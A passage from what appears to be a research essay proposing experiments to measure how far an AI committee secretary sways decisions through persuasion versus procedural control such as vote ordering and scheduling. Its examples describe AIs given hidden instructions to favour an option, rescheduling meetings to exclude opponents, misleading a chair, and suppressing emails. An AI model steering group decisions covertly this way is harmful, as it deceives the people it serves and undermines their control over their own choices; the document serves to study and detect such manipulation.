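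Companies that have signed the Code are still working out which manipulation scenarios to look for. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that the Commission's taskforce of signatories has discussed how to identify them. The companies could include a scenario in which a model prepares a legislature's agenda, but the Code's definition of harmful manipulation doesn't clearly require them to.

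## How can a test separate the two effects?

An evaluator testing an AI that prepares a legislature's agenda has to measure how much persuasion and procedure each change the decision. One way is to let the AI use persuasion, procedural changes, both or neither, and compare the decisions. This is a *crossed* or *factorial* experiment, a standard design in many fields.

### Switching persuasion and procedure on and off

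The evaluator instructs the AI to get option A chosen and assigns similar committees at random to four groups. In two groups the AI may talk to the members, and in two it may alter the procedure, so one group gets both and one gets neither. Suppose A wins this often:

| | AI may not alter the procedure | AI may alter the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| AI may not talk to members | 30% | 55% |
| AI may talk to members | 40% | 80% |

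Persuasion alone adds 10 points to A's win rate, and procedural change alone adds 25. If the two effects added up, A would win 65% of the time when the AI used both. A actually wins 80%, so 15 of the 50 points gained come from the *interaction*, the extra effect of combining them.

There is no single correct way to divide those 15 points. If the evaluator counts persuasion first, persuasion adds 10 points and procedure adds the other 40. If the evaluator counts procedure first, each adds 25. Averaging the two orders gives 17.5 points to persuasion and 32.5 to procedure, which splits the interaction evenly. This even split is a convention, so evaluators should also publish the 10, 25 and 15 separately.

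The effects of persuasion and scheduling can interact. Suppose four of the charity's five trustees favour selling the building and one opposes it. If the assistant writes a memo that changes the treasurer's mind, the sale still passes 3 to 2. If it instead schedules the meeting for when another supporter is away, the sale passes 3 to 1. If it does both, the vote is 2 to 2 and the sale fails. An evaluator who tested the memo and the rescheduling separately would conclude that neither could stop the sale.

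The committees that get no persuasion still need something to read. To measure the whole effect of persuasion, an evaluator could give them a neutral note about as long as the AI's messages, instead of one-sided cards like those Akbulut and colleagues used.

With the percentages above, an evaluator who wants an 80% chance of detecting the interaction at the usual significance threshold needs about 300 committees in each of the four groups, or 1,200 in all. About 55 committees per group would be enough to detect the averages of 17.5 and 32.5 points, because each average draws on all four groups.

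Recent experiments have been smaller. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* had 46 groups in each condition, and its 95% confidence intervals for the rate of correct decisions were 20.9% to 47.0% without an AI facilitator and 42.2% to 69.8% with one. With 46 committees in each of the four groups above, the margin of error on the interaction would be about 27 percentage points. Dropouts increase the number of recruits needed, because a committee that loses one member is often unusable. Parisi and colleagues recruited 796 people for the second part of their charity study and ended up with 675. At that rate, 1,200 committees of three would take about 4,200 recruits.

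Researchers already use crossed designs to study manipulation by AI models. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) ran 13,590 simulated scenarios with six models. They varied how far the instructions permitted manipulation, how much the model stood to gain, and how much manipulation would help. In one task, five AI agents on a committee rated four candidates, and the tested model had a hidden tie to one candidate. The main score measured how far the model's private ratings favoured that candidate before the discussion began. It didn't depend on the committee's final preference, so it can't show whether the model changed the outcome.

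### Paying people to have known preferences

An evaluator can also hold preferences fixed. Experimental economists often do this by paying participants according to the result, as Plott and Levine did in their agenda experiments. In the supplier committee, member 1 might receive £6 if A wins, £3 if B wins and nothing if C wins. Members 2 and 3 would receive the same amounts for their own first, second and third choices.

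The AI could still tell member 1 that C is an excellent supplier, but that wouldn't change what member 1 earns if C wins. If the AI changes the result anyway, it has probably altered the procedure, or members' beliefs about the procedure or about how the others will vote.

Payments don't remove every other motive, since someone might accept less money to be fair to the others. The evaluator can check for such motives by holding a single vote between two suppliers. Nobody earns more in that vote by choosing the supplier that pays them less, so anyone who chooses it has another motive or has misunderstood the rules.

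The payments also have to suit the effect being tested. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, participants earned a bonus only if all three chose the best candidate. That gave them a shared goal, but they didn't know which candidate would achieve it, so a facilitator could still change the result by changing what they believed about the candidates. A bonus for unanimity also rewards people for giving in to the majority. To isolate the effect of procedure, each member has to know what each option pays and must earn nothing extra for agreeing.

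### Recounting the same votes

A *counterfactual tally* is the result that the same votes would have produced under another procedure. In the notation O = F(A, N, R, v), the evaluator holds the votes *v* fixed and changes one of the other terms. Researchers do this when they recount past votes under thousands of alternative district maps.

Suppose an AI secretary has instructions to get supplier A chosen. It sends member 2 a memo that moves A from last place to second in that member's ranking. It also puts B against C in the first vote and leaves A for the second. If members rank the suppliers before and after the memo, and don't look ahead when they vote, the evaluator can work out four results:

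| | Usual agenda | Secretary's agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings before the memo | C wins | A wins |
| Rankings after the memo | A wins | A wins |

With the old rankings, the secretary's agenda changes the winner from C to A. With the new rankings, A beats both rivals head-to-head, so it wins in any order. Either the memo or the new agenda would have been enough to make A win, so the evaluator can't attribute the result to only one of them. An evaluator who recounted only the final rankings would see A win under both agendas and wrongly conclude that the order was harmless.

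A tally needs each member's complete ranking, not just their favourite, and the views of anyone the procedure left out, such as an absent treasurer.

The result can depend on whether members look ahead when they vote. If they do, the old rankings lead to B under the usual agenda and C under the secretary's. The evaluator should therefore compute the tally both for members who look ahead and for members who don't. If the results differ, it is best to have comparable committees vote under each agenda.

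Du's study of counting rules already does this by comparing the winners that two rules produce from the same ratings. Du also included control cases in which both people had the same favourite option. When the user had asked to decide for themselves how to combine the ratings, GPT-5.6 Sol still recommended the shared favourite every time, Claude Sonnet 5 did so 98.5% of the time and Qwen 3.6 Plus 82.8%. This shows that the models hadn't simply stopped making recommendations. An agenda test needs similar controls, such as committees with a Condorcet winner, where the order of one-to-one votes doesn't affect the result.

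### Letting a program compute every result

In a small election, a program can compute the winner for every ballot a voter might cast. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, from June 2026, uses this method to build a benchmark for AI voters. Each election has five voters, including the tested model. The model receives its assigned ranking of three to five candidates, the other four ballots, the voting rule and the rule for breaking ties. With five candidates, there are only 120 possible rankings, or 32 possible ballots under approval voting, where people vote for as many candidates as they like.

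In one example, one voter ranks *a* first, another ranks *b* first, and the model's assigned ranking is *c*, *b*, *a*. The candidate with the most first places wins, and ties go to *a*. An honest vote for *c* produces a three-way tie, so *a* wins. If the model votes for *b* instead, *b* wins by 2 votes to 1, which is better for the model. The program finds that no ballot can make *c* win, so voting for *b* is the best the model can do.

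The benchmark contains 600 elections under five voting rules. An insincere ballot would get the model a better result in only half of them, so the other half can show whether a model votes insincerely even when it gains nothing. The instructions come in four versions: vote honestly, get the best possible winner, remember that honest voting matters, or act as an expert in voting theory.

The paper gives no results for AI models, only baselines to compare them with. In elections where an insincere ballot would help, a voter who is always honest never finds a helpful one, a voter who picks ballots at random finds one 22% of the time, and the program always finds one. The random voter also votes insincerely in 93% of the elections where this can't help. This voter's success rate varies from 13% under the Borda count to 30% under instant-runoff voting, so a model's raw scores under different voting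 rules aren't directly comparable.

A high score would show that a model can exploit a voting rule when it knows everyone else's ballot, which voters in real elections rarely know. It would not measure agenda control, because the options, the order of votes and the counting rule are fixed in every test election.

The same method could test agenda control, though nobody appears to have published such a test. An evaluator could make the model the chair, assign it a favourite option, and show it the members' rankings and a list of changes it may make. The list could include changes to the order of votes and the usual forms of electoral control, such as deleting a candidate. *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (2026) analyses these forms. A program would then compute the winner after every permitted change.

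With three suppliers, there are only three orders to check. With five, there would be 60 if each winner met the next supplier. When the rankings contain a cycle, a chair that picked one of the three orders at random would get its favourite a third of the time. A model that got its favourite much more often than that would be using the rankings. Few random sets of rankings contain a cycle, so the evaluator would have to add more on purpose.

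### When beliefs can only be measured

Sometimes an evaluator can't fix preferences or stop the AI from persuading anyone. For example, an assistant may write a board's papers and set its agenda at the same time. The evaluator can still survey members' beliefs and use *causal mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, or *mediator*.

Let *M*(1) be what members believe when the AI takes part, and *M*(0) what they would believe without it. Let *Y*(*t*, *m*) be the outcome when *t* is 1 with the AI or 0 without it, and members hold beliefs *m*. Averaged over many committees:

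total effect = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))

direct effect = Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))

belief-mediated effect = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))

The direct effect is the difference the AI would make if members kept the beliefs they would have had without it. The belief-mediated effect is the further difference that the change in their beliefs makes, and the two add up to the total effect. In *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, first published in 2001), Pearl calls these *natural* effects because each person's beliefs stay where they would naturally have been. A *controlled* direct effect sets everyone's beliefs to a value the researcher chooses, much as payments set everyone's preferences.

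Suppose A wins 30% of the time with neither talking nor procedural changes, 40% with talking alone, 55% with procedural changes alone, and 80% with both. Suppose also that talking works only through beliefs and that the procedural changes don't affect beliefs. The 50-point increase can then be split in two valid ways. Measuring the direct effect before beliefs change gives 25 points (55 − 30), which leaves 25 for the belief-mediated effect (80 − 55). Measuring it after beliefs change gives 40 points (80 − 40) and leaves 10 for the belief-mediated effect (40 − 30).

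*Practical challenges in mediation analysis* (Schuler, Coffman and colleagues, 2024) relays a suggestion for choosing between the two splits. Researchers who ask whether any of the effect came through beliefs should use the first, and those who ask whether there was also a direct effect should use the second. If neither question has priority, they should report both.

The difficulty is that nobody can observe *Y*(1, *M*(0)). It describes a committee that works with the AI but holds the beliefs it would have held without it. Researchers therefore have to estimate it, often with two linear equations:

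M = α₁ + aT + error

Y = α₂ + cT + bM + error

Here *T* is 1 if the AI takes part and 0 if it doesn't. The belief-mediated effect is *a* × *b*, the direct effect is *c*, and the total effect is *c* + *ab*. Suppose the AI raises members' average support for A by 10 points, and each point of support raises A's chance of winning by one percentage point. The belief-mediated effect is then 10 percentage points. If A's chance rises by 30 percentage points in total, the direct effect is 20. These equations assume that a given change in belief has the same effect on the outcome with and without the AI. That is false whenever persuasion and procedure interact, so an evaluator who expects an interaction has to add a term for it.

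### The assumption that randomisation can't guarantee

Mediation analysis also assumes that no unmeasured factor affects both beliefs and the outcome. Suppose some committees have a forceful member who dislikes A. That member may lower the others' support for A and also get the vote postponed. Support and outcome will then be correlated even if support has no effect on the outcome.

Assigning the AI at random doesn't solve this, because the experiment still doesn't assign beliefs at random. *Semiparametric theory for causal mediation analysis* (2012) points out that even a randomised experiment can't enforce this part of the assumption. Researchers can only ask how badly it would have to fail to change their conclusion.

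Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, separated the two effects in the Ku Klux Klan rally experiment by Nelson, Clawson and Oxley. Among 136 students, tolerance of the Klan was 0.54 points lower on a seven-point scale after a story that emphasized public order than after one that emphasized free speech. Imai and colleagues estimated that 0.51 points of this difference came through how important students thought public order was.

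Students' ideology might have affected both answers. Conservatives tend to care more about public order and, in some cases, to have more sympathy for groups like the Klan. The researchers recalculated the result for different correlations between the unexplained parts of the two answers. The estimated effect through public order kept its direction unless that correlation was below −0.68. A correlation produced by ideology would probably be positive, so it wouldn't reverse the estimated direction. The size of the effect is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.97 points.

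Their check doesn't cover factors that the treatment changes, which are likely when an AI runs meetings. If the assistant schedules the trustees' vote for a day when the treasurer is away, the other trustees don't hear the treasurer's argument for selling, and the sale loses a vote. The AI has caused an absence that affects both beliefs and the outcome. Schuler and colleagues explain that researchers can't in general estimate natural effects in this situation, even if they measure the factor. The crossed experiment avoids the problem because it assigns permission to talk and permission to alter the procedure separately.

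### How a poor survey makes an effect look procedural

Surveys measure beliefs imperfectly because people misread questions, answer carelessly or give a different number on another day. A scale's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between people, and many researchers consider 0.80 acceptable. Schuler and colleagues calculate that, in a linear model, a belief scale with that reliability makes the belief-mediated effect look about 20% too small. The total effect stays the same, so the missing part is wrongly counted in the direct effect.

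Suppose an AI only talks to members and raises A's chance of winning by 20 points, entirely by changing their beliefs. If the measure of beliefs has a reliability of 0.80, the analysis attributes about 16 points to beliefs and 4 to a direct effect. Someone who took "direct" to mean "procedural" would wrongly conclude that the AI had changed the procedure.

Asking about the wrong belief causes the same error. *Causation, mediation and explanation* emphasises that researchers can misclassify a mediator by failing to identify the factor that matters, as well as through noise. If the assistant misleads the chair about the treasurer's calendar, even a reliable survey about the sale won't detect that false belief, so the belief's effect will look direct.

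Asking several questions about each belief reduces the noise, and statistical corrections can remove some of the remaining bias. We also propose a new check, using the committees in which the AI could talk but not alter the procedure. Any direct effect in these committees can't be procedural, so it must come from beliefs the survey missed or from something else, such as pressure to turn up and vote. If this group shows a direct effect of 4 points, a similar effect elsewhere is only weak evidence of procedural influence.

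### Testing an AI committee secretary

No published study appears to have combined these methods to test an AI that runs a committee's procedure. The test below is a proposal, built partly from established methods.

| Component | Status |
|---|---|
| Crossed experiment | Established |
| Payments that fix preferences | Established in laboratory economics |
| Counterfactual tally | Established for district maps; Du applies it to counting rules |
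| Mediation analysis | Established, but relies on an assumption nobody can fully check |
| Program that checks every ballot | Published in 2026, without model results |
| Program that checks every agenda | New proposal |
| Persuasion-only check on belief surveys | New proposal |
| The committee-secretary test as a whole | New proposal |

Each committee of five people would choose one of four charities to receive real money. An AI secretary would write a briefing note, draft the motions, schedule the meeting and decide the order of one-to-one votes between charities. In some committees, the secretary would have a hidden instruction to favour one charity, which the evaluator picks at random. In the others, its only instruction would be to help the committee decide. Picking the charity at random separates the effect of the instruction from any existing bias in the model towards a particular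 charity.

The evaluator would also switch the secretary's powers on and off, as in the crossed experiment. Where the secretary may not alter the procedure, the committee would draw lots for the order. Where it may not persuade, members would get a neutral note that a person wrote. The record of each committee would contain:

- a log of every procedural act, with its time, the situation before and after it, who authorised it and whether the secretary told the members;
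- private surveys, before and after the meeting, of how members rank the charities, what they believe about them, and what they think the rules are and the others want;
- every vote, and a full ranking from each member, including anyone who was absent;
- the winner under each of the 12 possible orders, calculated both with and without members looking ahead.

A program can easily score parts of the log. In another task in the study by Zaman and colleagues, an AI sorted 20 emails under a hidden instruction to hold back those on a certain topic. The score was the share of emails on that topic that the AI misdirected, minus the share of other emails that it misdirected. The subtraction keeps ordinary sorting errors from counting as suppression. When the instructions openly permitted manipulation, four of the six models scored above 0.25, while Claude's score stayed at about zero. An evaluator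 could likewise compare how often the secretary drops or delays proposals that hurt its assigned charity with how often it drops or delays other proposals.

Scoring other acts requires judgement, such as deciding whether a motion's wording is slanted. People should score these without knowing which charity the secretary favours, and the evaluator should publish how often they agree. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, two people classified a sample of the messages, and their agreement ranged from 0.66 to 0.79 across categories, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The surveys and the wording of the motions can also include the checks that separate framing from persuasion.

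The test also needs human secretaries with the same instructions, powers and information as the AI. Otherwise, the evaluator can't tell whether the AI steers committees more than a person would. Neither that study nor Parisi and colleagues' charity experiment included a human facilitator, partly because of the cost. Parisi and colleagues add that human facilitators differ from one another, which makes comparisons less precise. An evaluator would need many human secretaries, each working with several committees, because a single skilled or biased person could distort the comparison.

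A simulation of hospital meetings suggests how much the person in charge might matter. *Consistent but Biased* (2026) replayed the same evidence to groups of AI agents and changed only the personality that the prompt gave the chair and its deputy. The chair ruled for immediate surgery in 2% of runs with an avoidant personality, 57% with no assigned personality and 93% with an autocratic one. But the chair also made the final ruling, so the results reflect both its influence on the discussion and its own judgement. In the proposed test, only the members vote.

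### What to report

Evaluators should report how often each option wins in each group, with confidence intervals, before dividing the effect into parts. They should then give the effect of persuasion alone, the effect of procedure alone and the interaction. If they also report an even split, they should label it a convention.

The report should include effects that were too small to reverse a decision. When the memo changed the treasurer's mind in the 4 to 1 committee, the sale still went through, but its margin fell from three votes to one, so one more changed vote would have stopped it. For each committee, the evaluator can report the margin with and without the AI's acts and the smallest number of changed votes that would have reversed the decision. The report should also include failed attempts, since an AI secretary that fails to remove an option may succeed with a less attentive committee.

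Reporting the share of the effect due to beliefs as a single percentage can mislead. If persuasion raises A's chance of winning by 10 points and a clumsy change to the agenda lowers it by 10, the total effect is zero and the share is undefined, even though both effects are real. A low total should therefore never be the only evidence that a secretary is harmless.

For the mediation analysis, Schuler and colleagues recommend that researchers state the question, show the assumed causes in a diagram, report when they measured each variable, and test how sensitive the result is to their assumptions. But one review that Schuler and colleagues describe found that more than half of mediation studies measured the mediator and the outcome at the same time, which makes it hard to tell which affected which. Two other reviews found sensitivity analyses in fewer than 5% of studies.

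In the secretary test, the second belief survey should come after the discussion but before the vote. Stating an opinion in a survey may make people stick to it when they vote, so some committees should skip that survey. If those committees vote differently from the rest, the survey is affecting the result.

### Difficulties

People may vote differently once the procedure changes, and a tally of old votes leaves this out. An evaluator can estimate how much it matters by comparing the tally with real votes under the new procedure. Suppose that, based on the tally, a new voting order should raise A's chance of winning by 30 percentage points, but the chance rises by only 18 points in committees that vote in that order. The 12-point difference estimates how much changing their votes protected the members.

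Procedures also shape beliefs over time. Members who never see a proposal on the agenda may stop thinking of it as realistic, and adding participants can change existing members' views. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports that AI agents shifted what human groups agreed on through ordinary participation in repeated discussions, without messages designed to persuade. The effect didn't simply grow with the proportion of agents. In a crossed experiment, such a change would count as procedural, because the AI caused it by altering who took part. Researchers could survey the committees that had only procedural changes to see whether beliefs had moved as well, and run several rounds of decisions to see whether the change builds up.

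Testing only close votes exaggerates how often a small effect changes the outcome. Suppose a memo changes one supporter's vote 20% of the time. In committees that would have split 3 to 2 in favour, it reverses the result 20% of the time, and in committees that would have split 4 to 1 or 5 to 0, it never does. An evaluator who tests only 3 to 2 committees will report a 20-point effect. If only 30% of an institution's decisions are that close, the average effect is 6 points. Tests that deliberately include many cycles have the same problem. They are useful for finding out what a model can do, but evaluators need to reweight the results before using them to estimate how often that ability would change an outcome.

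Laboratory groups also differ from institutions. Strangers who meet online for an hour have no shared history, no staff to check the agenda and no reason to protect their reputation with one another. Real committees might notice a biased secretary sooner, or trust a familiar one too much. The type of task also matters. Zaman and colleagues ranked six models by how much each model manipulated in each of five tasks, and the average correlation between the rankings was only 0.055. A model that behaves well as secretary to a charity committee might therefore behave differently when it prepares a budget vote.

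An institution could begin with meetings it has already held, giving the AI the original papers and comparing the agendas it drafts with the ones the committee used. This can't show how members would have responded, but it puts no real decision at risk and could reveal whether the AI repeatedly drops the same kind of proposal or puts it last. If the AI does neither, the institution could run a trial on minor decisions, with the members' consent, and choose at random before each meeting whether the AI or the usual secretary prepares it.
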